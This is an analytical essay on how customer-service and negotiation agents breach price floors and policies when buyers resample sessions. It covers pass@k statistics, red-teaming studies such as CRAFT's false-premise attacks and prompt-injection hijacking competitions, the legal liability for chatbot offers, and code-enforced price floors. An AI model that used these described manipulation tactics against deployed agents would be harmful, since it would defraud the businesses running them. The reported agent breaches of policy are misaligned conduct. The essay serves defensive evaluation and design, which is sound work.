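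A tester has to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, use a standard formula. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs end in a breach, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n include no breach. Suppose one run in four ended in a breach. Three of the six possible pairs of runs avoid it, so pass@2 is 50%. The tester does this for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the breach rates first and applying 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average would treat every task as equally weak.

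### Customer-service agents under repeated attack

Nakash and colleagues at IBM tested agents whose instructions include a company policy, using tasks adapted from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In 20 airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. In 30 retail tasks, the agent must verify the customer's identity before it acts. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, so merely confusing the agent doesn't count.

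In these tests, a group of language models called CRAFT plays the customer and has access to the policy. One model picks out the rules that block what the customer wants. Another invents a false premise, for example that the customer bought travel insurance. A third lists facts to avoid mentioning, such as the ticket being a basic economy fare, and a fourth holds the conversation.

Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o playing the customer. The last column gives the rate four tries would reach if all tasks were equally likely to be breached on each try.

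| Agent | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries | 4 tries, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 70.0% | 79.2% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, airline | 71.3% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, airline | 53.8% | 71.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5, airline | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
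| Qwen2.5, retail | 31.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 78.2% |

Because each task had only four runs, these rates are enough to work out how often each task failed. Against the GPT-4o airline agent, the attack succeeded in all four runs on 11 of the 20 tasks, in some runs on six, and in none on three. If the attack had a 70% chance of success in every run on every task, it would have succeeded in all four runs on about five tasks, and it would have failed in all four on three or more tasks less than once in a thousand such experiments. The 70% average therefore combines many tasks on which the agent nearly always gives in with a few on which it seems to resist.

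The Qwen2.5 airline agent gave in at least once on every task. Its results are roughly what one would expect if its chance of giving in were 80% on every task, so there is little sign that the chance varied between tasks.

A single-session score can also rank agents differently from a score over several sessions. On one try, DeepSeek-V3 looks much safer than GPT-4o mini, with a failure rate of 54% against 71%. After four tries, it no longer looks safer, having failed on 17 airline tasks to GPT-4o mini's 16, though a difference of one task is too small to show that DeepSeek-V3 is worse.

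GPT-4o's 2.5% breach rate in retail is based on only three breaches in 120 conversations, two of them on the same task.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that only change the agent's prompt. One told the agent that the policy outranks anything the customer writes, one repeated the whole policy before every reply, and one repeated only the rules relevant to the request. Repeating the relevant rules worked best, but after four tries CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of airline tasks on average across five agents, compared with 88% without a defence. The gaps between defences narrowed as the number of tries grew, so a test with one conversation per task would have overstated how useful the best one was against a persistent customer.

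CRAFT didn't learn from one run to the next, though a real buyer's software could. But it had access to the policy, while a customer usually doesn't know the shop's price floor.

### Newer agents

The agents in that study all date from around 2024. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' TACT-Bench tests much newer ones and hides the policy from the simulated customer. On its basic version, failure rates were 28% for Claude Opus 4.8, 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48% for Mistral-Large-3. The tasks and the definition of failure differ from those of Nakash and colleagues, so the drop from 70% to 28% doesn't measure progress. But the newer rates show that agents still breached policy in ordinary customer-service conversations as of mid-2026.

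Much of the failure came from the customer's persistence and cover story. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate fell from 28% to 12% when the simulated customer had no prepared tactics and knew only its goal and the available facts.

These rates are per conversation, so they only set limits on the failure rate over several conversations. If the average failure rate is p, the rate after k independent tries lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. It stays at p if the attack always works on some tasks and never on the rest, and it reaches the upper limit if all tasks are equally weak. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate after four tries could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 73%. For an agent with a 1% breach rate and 100 sessions per item, the range is 1% to 63%.

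TACT-Bench's data could narrow that range. Each of its 17 attack scenarios has nine versions with different names, orders and amounts, so the versions are almost repeats of one negotiation. Counting the failures in each scenario would show whether they cluster.

### Attempts and targets

Tests of prompt injection more often give results by number of attempts. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency. CAISI tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against five things an attacker might make it do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

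If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the success rate over 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. Some attacks must therefore have been far less likely to succeed than others. CAISI also points out that the average gives equal weight to a harmless email and a ransom demand.

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models now include similar figures. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which uses attacks collected in a public competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been 38%. The older figures for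 Claude Opus 4.5 went up to 100 attempts, but the July figures stop at 15. The July figures are also hard to compare with later ones, because the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's results from an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each scenario are more useful for a seller because they include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

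| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning and no added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The success rates per attempt are almost the same, but the weaknesses are distributed differently. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, whereas equal chances would have produced successes in about 27. On the computer tasks, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each. A shop whose agent breached its floor in 0.55% of sessions could have either pattern. If one item causes all the breaches, the shop can stop letting the agent negotiate that item, but it can't tell from the average that it should.

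The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, a safeguard on the coding tasks lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11. The difference may well be due to chance.

Anthropic describes these conditions as generous to the attacker, who usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection by trying repeatedly. Unfamiliarity with the system hardly hinders a buyer who resamples, since it is already negotiating with the agent it wants to exploit.

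The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier public competition on Gray Swan's platform, with different scenarios. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. But participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. A negotiation test has the same problem. If the scripted buyer walks away whenever the agent's first counter-offer is high, the breach rate per session opened will be much lower than the rate per session carried through to a final price.

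Participants broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That number can keep rising after the share of targets broken at least once levels off, because attackers can return to the same weakness. A shop loses as much from the second and third breaches on an item as from the first, so its losses can keep growing too.

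### Which sessions end in a sale

A test weights every session equally, but a shop earns or loses money only on sessions that end in a sale, and a buyer who resamples chooses which sessions do.

Suppose 1,000 customers each negotiate once with the agent in the worked example and accept whatever price they get. On average, 990 pay about $90 and ten pay $60, so the average sale is $89.70. Then suppose a reseller opens 1,000 sessions and buys only after a breach. It makes about ten purchases, all at $60. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, with a breach rate of 1%, but in the second case the average sale is almost $30 lower and every sale is $20 below the floor.

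Most shops would have both kinds of buyer. The next table starts with 1,000 customers who negotiate once and adds sessions by buyers who wait for a breach. The loss is how far the price falls below the floor, averaged over all sales.

| Added sessions | Breach rate per session | Completed sales | Sales below the floor | Average sale | Loss per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | $89.70 | $0.20 |
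| 1,000 | 1% | 1,010 | 2% | $89.41 | $0.40 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 10% | $87.00 | $2.00 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 51% | $74.85 | $10.10 |

With 1,000 added sessions, buyers who resample get half of all breaches, but the average sale price falls by only 29 cents. A shop that watched its average price would probably attribute the drop to chance. The share of sales below the floor doubles, which is easier to notice, while the breach rate per session doesn't change.

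Buyers who shop around for ordinary discounts cause a milder version of the same effect. When each buyer runs ten sessions, they pay $83.43 on average, although the average session still ends at $89.70.

The loss also depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise. If a customer who would have paid $90 pays $60, the shop loses $30. A reseller who would never have bought at an ordinary price doesn't replace another sale, so the shop loses the difference between $60 and its cost to supply the item. If the floor includes some profit, that difference is less than $20.

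### How many clean tests a seller needs

Suppose a seller runs 100 test sessions and sees no breach. An agent with a 3% breach rate would pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is 0.048. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only breach rates above about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n clean tests the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

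At that highest rate, a buyer who opened 100 sessions would have a 95% chance of a breach. An agent that passes 100 tests could therefore still give in at least once to nearly every buyer who tries 100 times.

A seller can instead start from the number of sessions it expects and work backwards. To keep the chance of any breach in N sessions below 5%, the breach rate p must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^N < 0.05

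which for large N means that p must be below about 0.051/N. Showing this with clean tests takes about 3/p sessions, or 58 times N.

| Sessions by buyers | Highest acceptable breach rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,840 |
| 10,000 | 0.00051% | 584,000 |

Ten thousand sessions is not many for software that costs a cent or less per session. At the costs given earlier, 584,000 tests would cost about $4,300 with two small models negotiating and about $64,000 with two stronger models at 5.5 cents each per session. A large retailer could afford that once. But the result applies only to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one buyer's script, and the seller would have to repeat the tests if any of these changed.

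The agent also needs a breach rate well below the acceptable rate to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a breach rate of one in a million, about a fifth of the acceptable rate, would still have a 44% chance of breaching its floor at least once in 584,000 sessions. If the seller decided in advance to tolerate one breach, the test would need about 925,000 sessions.

Spreading the tests over a catalogue makes them less informative about each item. With 1,000 items, 584,000 sessions come to 584 per item, and 584 sessions without a breach rule out only breach rates above about 0.5% for that item. An item with a 0.1% rate would show no breach in 584 sessions more than half the time, and a buyer who concentrated on it would need 1,000 sessions on average to get one.

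The same arithmetic applies to published results. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards resisted all ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts are treated as independent, the result rules out attack success rates above 0.23%. If some scenarios are weak and the rest are safe, 129 is the better sample size, and as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be weak.

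If ordinary program code checked the price outside the language model, the seller could skip most of this testing and would only have to verify that code.

### Forecasting breaches too rare to observe

Sellers who can't run hundreds of thousands of sessions have to forecast the results from fewer. SABER predicts the result of 1,000 jailbreak attempts from 100 by fitting a curve to the successful attacks on many targets. This requires some successful attacks, and a seller whose agent rarely concedes may not have seen any.

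Even when some attacks succeed, most of the uncertainty comes from the targets that survived the test. Nakash and colleagues' GPT-4o airline agent survived all four runs on three tasks. Four clean runs on a task are compatible with any breach rate up to 53%. If the chance of a breach on these three tasks is 10% per run, 25 runs would raise the overall attack success rate from 85% to about 99%, but if it is zero, the rate stays at 85% however often the customer tries.

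A seller might try to forecast from prices instead, by looking at how quickly they become rarer towards the low end. This could work for an agent whose prices roughly follow a bell curve, because the seller could estimate the lowest price in 10,000 sessions fairly well from a few hundred ordinary ones. It fails for the agent in the worked example, because the seller couldn't predict the $60 price from the agent's ordinary prices.

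A seller who runs its own model can also read the probability the model assigned to each possible word. If the agent is about to name a price and the model gives "$60" a probability of one in 100,000, the seller can see that in a single session, whereas it would take about 100,000 sessions to observe one such breach. Averaging these probabilities over many sessions would give an estimate of the breach rate even if no breach occurred.

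Using the model's output probabilities to estimate how likely the agent is to concede also has limits. An agent can agree to $60 in many different words, and the decisive step may happen long before the price comes up, for instance when the agent accepts a false claim that the item is damaged. If none of the test sessions includes such a step, the probabilities at the end will be misleadingly low. A seller who rents its model may not have access to these probabilities at all.

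None of these forecasts covers a buyer who behaves differently from the one in the test. In Nakash and colleagues' retail tasks, a simulated customer without any strategy never got GPT-4o to skip the identity check in 120 conversations, but CRAFT succeeded three times in the same number. CAISI saw a much larger jump, from 11% of a set of office tasks with the strongest existing attack to 81% with one that testers had developed specifically for the model. Willison (2026) makes the same point about an assistant that had resisted 6,000 hijacking attempts, and advises against relying on such a record where an attack could do irreversible damage.

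Sellers can get some protection by testing their agents with scripts that have worked on other agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If negotiation is similar, a script that gets a concession from a strong agent is a better test than one that has only worked on a weak agent.

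### What to report

A seller reporting on its agent should give the breach rate for a stated number of sessions per item, chosen to match how many a determined buyer could run. Giving rates for both one session and 100 sessions would be reasonable. For a catalogue, the seller should calculate each item's rate before averaging, and list the worst items separately. The seller should also specify the model version, the temperature, the buyer's scripts and whether abandoned sessions count.

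The breach rate doesn't show how far below the floor an agent sells. Suppose the floor is $80, and one agent sells at $79 in 1% of sessions while another sells at $20 in 0.1%. The first breaches the floor ten times as often, but each breach costs the shop $1, compared with $60 for the second. At a cent per session, a buyer could find the $20 price for about $10 in session costs. The report should therefore include the lowest price in the test and the number of sessions run, because the lowest of 100 prices is a poor guide to the lowest of 10,000.

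The loss per completed sale depends on how the buyer negotiates, so the seller should calculate it at least twice, once for customers who negotiate a single time and once for buyers who run many sessions and buy only when the agent concedes.

Suppose the seller in the worked example ran 1,000 test sessions on its item and saw ten breaches. It would report a breach rate of 1% per session, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 1.8%. At those rates, a buyer who ran 100 sessions would have between a 38% and an 84% chance of getting at least one breach. The lowest price would be $60. The average loss against the floor would be 20 cents per sale if every buyer negotiated once, and $20 per sale if every buyer kept starting new sessions until one produced a breach.

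## Whether a price the agent concedes binds the seller

Whether the shop must legally honour its agent's $60 offer depends on how far the sale has progressed and what the buyer knew.

### Chat, checkout and payment

The agent's written statement that it will sell for $60 can by itself be an offer, but in common-law countries a seller can usually withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts it. A buyer who runs more sessions before accepting the $60 could therefore lose it.

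The conceded price may also be too absurd to bind the seller. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* shows a social media post in which a chatbot agrees to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and calls the deal legally binding. A contract requires both sides to intend to make one, and hardly anyone would think a car dealer intended to sell at that price. It is much more believable that a seller would intend to sell a $100 item for $60.

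A dealer in Toronto tried to withdraw a believable offer its chatbot had made. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his used BMW and booked an appointment to complete the deal. It had wrongly used his car loan balance as the purchase price. An employee told him the offer wasn't valid and the real figure was closer to $20,000. The dealer honoured the offer after CBC News contacted it, so no court had to decide whether the offer was binding.

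The buyer has a stronger case if the shop's checkout accepts the price, because the ordering system has then confirmed what the agent wrote. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a case where this didn't happen, though the only source is an anonymous Reddit post. A customer of a small British shop spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds. The checkout refused the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

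The buyer's position is strongest once the shop has taken the $60 and sent the item. The sale may still be reversed if the buyer knew the price was a mistake.

### Who answers for the agent's words

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused the refund because its policy ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference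 between the full and reduced fares.

The tribunal based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise as a contract. That claim required a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. If a shop withdraws a $60 offer before the buyer pays, the buyer has lost only the session costs, perhaps a dollar. The ruling would apply more closely if the agent had told a customer to pay $90 now and claim $30 back later.

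A German court has also held a business responsible for its chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against two doctors whose chatbot allegedly credited them with specialist titles they did not have. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. DLA Piper found no similar ruling in the United States, though a 2025 California law stops defendants in some civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

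The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise did not express the company's will, and that the user could not reasonably rely on it because such output is uncertain and probabilistic. The case concerned a general-purpose chatbot, and a shop that has an agent negotiate its prices gives customers much more reason to rely on them. Without that distinction, the court's reasoning would make nearly every negotiated price doubtful.

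Lawyers disagree about whether a shop's software agent is an agent in law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that such software is instead a tool of whoever uses it. Pinsent Masons, writing about English law, applies the rules for human agents, under which a deal binds the seller only if it is within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The $80 floor would then limit the agent's actual authority, but a customer who doesn't know the floor could still rely on the authority the agent appears to have. Hinojosa argues that courts should hold businesses to chatbot promises on this ground. The hidden floor therefore probably doesn't free the shop under either view, unless the buyer had reason to think the agent was exceeding its authority.

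The answer could change if agents became legal entities. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a proposal for a type of company designed for AI agents. Ohio's electronic transactions statute, which Trellis reproduces, already allows software on both sides of a sale to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

### When the buyer knows that a price is wrong

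A buyer who knows that a seller stated a price by mistake generally cannot hold the seller to it. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake because only one side is mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the rule to contracts made entirely by software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its own pricing program, which lost access to outside market prices. Few orders remained on the exchange, and Quoine's system automatically bought ether for two customers at the best price available. The only sell orders left came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose software was set to sell ether for about 10 bitcoin each when it had no market prices to work from, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

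B2C2 won by four judges to one. The majority held that a mistake about a term of the contract, such as the price, can make it void, but a mistake about the surrounding circumstances cannot. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, so the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail.

The majority also held that when no person takes part in the sale, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's, from the time of writing the program until the contract. It therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept such a price, and meant to profit from that. It found that he did not, because he had set the price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

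The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance took this to show that B2C2 recognized the error at once. He would have let Quoine undo the trades.

It is uncertain whether agreeing to a price below the floor is a mistake about a term of the contract. The shop would compare the $60 to a mistyped price. The buyer would say that the shop's mistake was assuming its agent would obey the floor, much as Quoine's customers assumed that the exchange would work. The shop could answer that its agent, unlike the programs in the Quoine case, broke its instructions.

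The majority's rule about knowledge covers only deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The shop's agent is not deterministic, but the buyer's knowledge is what matters here, and the buyer's software may well be deterministic if it sends a fixed script and accepts any price below a set limit. A court could then ask why the buyer chose that limit.

### What 99 higher prices tell the buyer

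Suppose the agent refuses to go below $85 in 99 sessions and offers $60 in the hundredth. No ruling found so far concerns a buyer who opened repeated sessions, so a court would have to decide for the first time whether this buyer knew the price was an error.

The shop's best evidence is the sessions the buyer discarded. A customer who negotiates once and gets $60 sees only a 40% discount, which is not unusual in a sale. A buyer with 99 earlier prices sees that $60 is $25 below the lowest of them and about ten standard deviations below their average. The buyer also kept turning down $85 when further sessions were very unlikely to produce a lower ordinary price, which makes sense only if the buyer hoped for something other than an ordinary deal. Not looking at the records may not protect the buyer, because the Singapore court counts deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

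The buyer can reply that prices vary in any haggling, and that a search ends with the lowest one. Buyers don't have to tell a seller that they would have paid more. The buyer also doesn't know the shop's price floor, and the shop might have wanted an occasional $60 sale to clear old stock or test how customers respond to a large discount. The shop also chose an agent whose prices vary and left it free to agree to any of them.

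The shop's argument seems stronger against a buyer whose software was set to reject every ordinary price than against someone who was comparing quotes for a discount and came across $60 in the third session. It would hardly apply to a sale at $79. The same $60 offer may therefore bind the shop if the customer negotiated once, but not if the customer's software rejected other prices until $60 appeared.

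The result also depends on where the case is heard. The Singapore court can set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible branch of the law, if the buyer should have known of the mistake and also acted unconscionably. According to its judgment, English courts probably have no such power and require actual knowledge, while courts in British Columbia have granted relief where the other side merely should have known.

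### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 and published it with a guide the next year (UNCITRAL, 2025). It provides rules for contracts made by software, including software that is not deterministic, but has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The agent's $60 offer would therefore count as the shop's. But under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the buyer can't rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it.

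| Rule | What the buyer must have known | What else the shop must show |
|---|---|---|
| Common law in Singapore | That the shop had made a mistake | The mistake concerned a term of the contract |
| Equity in Singapore | What a reasonable person would have known about the mistake | The buyer acted unconscionably |
| Article 8 of the model law | That the shop did not expect the price, or enough that the buyer should have realized this | The shop could not reasonably have expected the price |

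The 99 higher prices would help the shop prove what the buyer knew, but the shop might not be able to show that it didn't expect the concession. If it had run 1,000 test sessions and found ten breaches, it could hardly call another breach unexpected. A shop that ran no tests might not do better, because the standard is what it could reasonably have expected, and published studies show that agents sometimes sell below their limits.

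The shop could reply that it expected a few breaches but not this particular sale. UNCITRAL's guide lends this some support. It records a statement made during the drafting that an action is unexpected if it would have led the party to refuse the contract or demand fundamentally different terms. The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what a party knows or intends when software acts for it, but left the question to the courts.

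### Terms that call chat prices non-binding

A shop can try to avoid these questions by stating that prices in the chat do not bind it, as Kimi does in the rules for a bargaining promotion. Such agreements override Article 8. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for businesses.

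The shop has to make the term part of the contract. Quoine had warned in a risk notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but under its main agreement completed orders were irreversible. The Singapore court found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline had not provided them.

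In the United States, much depends on how the company presents its terms. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to send a customer's claim to arbitration because xAI's sign-up page did not display its terms conspicuously enough. Proskauer describes a case from the same year in which a court enforced an arbitration clause because the customer had accepted the terms by clicking. Both cases concerned arbitration, but courts would probably apply the same test to a notice about chat prices.

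Under consumer law, a term may not bind customers even if they have seen it. In the EU and the UK, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A statement that the checkout price is final seems fairly safe. UK rules already require a trader to show the total price directly before the order, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*. A term that let the shop cancel a paid order whenever it disliked the agent's price would be easier to challenge.

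It is unclear how courts would treat a disclaimer from a shop that invites customers to bargain. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered whether a clause limiting the deal to the written contract could be enforced against a consumer in Canada. Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should not protect a business that presents its chatbot as an official channel. Retailers may also find it harder to disown their agents' mistakes if they hold customers responsible for similar mistakes. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that Target treats orders placed by its shopping assistant as authorized by the customer, even when the assistant makes a mistake.

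A shop could also forbid repeated sessions in its terms. A US appeals court ruling in August made computer-access claims harder to bring against AI agents that work through a customer's own account, but it left retailers free to sue over their terms of service (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

### Who would have to sue

Few people would go to court over the $25 difference between $60 and the best ordinary price, so whichever side would have to sue will usually give up. If the shop notices the sale before sending the item, it can cancel and refund the $60, which leaves the buyer to sue. Once the buyer has the item, the shop would have to sue.

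Cancelling most of these sales may not stop the search. If only one in five stands, and the buyer can still pay $85 after a cancellation, another session is worth 5 cents instead of 25. If each session costs a cent, the search is profitable as long as more than 4% of the sales stand.

If a reseller buys the item 50 times at $60, the shop receives $1,000 less than it would have at its floor price, which may be enough to justify a lawsuit. The repeated purchases would suggest that the reseller knew it was exploiting the agent. But if the shop had sent the first 49 items without complaint, the reseller could argue that it had good reason to think the shop accepted that price.

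## Setting the price outside the language model

A shop could avoid most of these disputes by letting ordinary program code decide the price and having the language model only put it into words. Reminding the model of the price floor in its prompt at best makes a breach rarer, but if the code never produces a price of $60, opening more sessions doesn't help the buyer.

### One turn of a negotiation

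Suppose a buyer bids $60 and adds that the box looks damaged. The shop's program could handle the message in four steps.

1. A parser picks out the item and the bid. It ignores the remark about the box.
2. The pricing code compares the bid with the floor and with its own last offer, and returns a decision, such as a counter-offer of $91.
3. The language model receives this decision and writes a polite reply around it. It doesn't need to know the floor, so no buyer can talk it into revealing the number.
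4. A check compares the price in the reply with $91. If they differ, the program discards the reply and sends a standard sentence instead.

*E-Commerce Bench* takes a similar approach with its simulated suppliers and gives two reasons for not leaving prices to a language model. Random sampling would change a supplier's prices from one run to the next, and an eloquent buyer could talk the supplier below its own price floor.

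The benchmark checks the price at the sale but not in the chat message. A purchase goes through only if its price is within 0.005 yuan of the code's current quote, so a buyer can't purchase at a wrong price stated in the chat. A real shop should check the message too, because a message that wrongly offers a customer $60 is still a written offer, which raises legal questions.

A check of only the current price would miss promises about later orders. Some of the benchmark's suppliers are frauds, and one kind guarantees a large discount on the next order, but the code never applies it. A shop's model could make a similar promise by mistake.

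The suppliers' pricing code first decides whether to accept the buyer's bid, then whether to walk away. If it does neither, it makes a counter-offer:

new quote = last quote − λ × (last quote − floor) + a random amount

The code never lets the new quote rise above the last one or fall below the floor. Ignoring the random amount, if the floor is $80, the last quote was $95 and λ is 0.2, the next quote would be $92 and the one after that $89.60. λ shrinks when the buyer raises its bids quickly, so the supplier lowers its price more slowly for an eager buyer.

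In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol was buying a health supplement from a supplier whose hidden floor was ¥101.27. It pointed out that its last order had cost ¥103.11 and asked for the same price again. It bid ¥102, ¥103.11 and ¥110. The supplier countered with ¥131.44, ¥118.92 and ¥116.74, and the agent accepted the last offer. The reminder about the earlier order didn't affect the price, because the code that sets it reads only the bids.

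### What stays random

The language model's wording still differs between runs of the benchmark, and the delivery times that suppliers advertise can differ too. The pricing code also uses random numbers, but it generates them from a seed based on the supplier, the product and how many times the two sides have negotiated over that product. A buyer that makes the same bids at the same point in another run therefore gets the same prices.

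A buyer can still resample within a run. Once a negotiation ends in a deal or a rejection, the next one over the same product has the same floor but a new seed. For an honest supplier of the supplement, the opening quote averages about ¥149.81, with a standard deviation of about ¥4.50.

Over 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 tested models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down as the year went on. But they were running whole businesses, and each message used half an hour of a simulated ten-hour working day. Software built to resample would have fewer distractions.

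### Hard floors and repeatable quotes

The benchmark's suppliers have a hard floor, a set price below which the code rejects any sale. They don't give repeatable quotes, which would guarantee the same buyer the same price for the same item in every session, at least for a set period such as a week.

For the item listed at $100, the table shows the lowest price a buyer can expect under both defences, from one session and from 99.

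| Defence | 1 session | 99 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $89.70 | $69.28 |
| Hard floor, and the code raises any breach to $80 | $89.90 | $81.89 |
| Hard floor, and a refused breach leads to an ordinary price | $90.00 | $85.10 |
| Repeatable quote | $90.00 | $90.00 |

A hard price floor alone stops the $60 sales, but ordinary prices still vary, so a buyer with 99 sessions still saves $4.90 by resampling.

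When the model tries to sell at $60, the shop does better if the code refuses the price and goes back to the ordinary range. If the code instead raises the price to the $80 floor and completes the sale, a buyer with 99 sessions has a 63% chance of paying $80, which is less than any ordinary price.

A shop can make quotes repeatable by computing the seed from the item, the customer's account and the week. One customer might then get $87 in every session that week and another $93, while the average stays at $90. But a buyer with 99 accounts would get 99 draws and pay about $85.10 again, so this works only if the shop can recognise a buyer across accounts. A single price of $90 for everyone doesn't have this weakness.

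Code that responds to bids can be exploited in another way. Suppose it settles at $92 with buyers who raise their bids quickly and at $86 with those who raise them slowly. The same bids always lead to the same price, but a buyer can try different bids in different sessions until it finds ones that lead to $86. It can then get that price every time, and so can anyone it tells. To prevent this, the final price must not depend on how the buyer bargains.

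### Whether a pricing rule bargains worse

A fixed rule might lose deals that a more flexible language model would have made. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* tests this with simulated freight brokers, who pay trucking companies (carriers) to move loads. The broker is the buyer here, so it starts low and raises its offers. In round t of at most ten, the rule offers

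lowest rate + (t / 10)^(1/β) × (target rate − lowest rate)

A large β makes the broker concede early, and a small one makes it hold out. The rule sets β according to the gap between the lowest rate and the target, so that the broker concedes early when there is little to gain.

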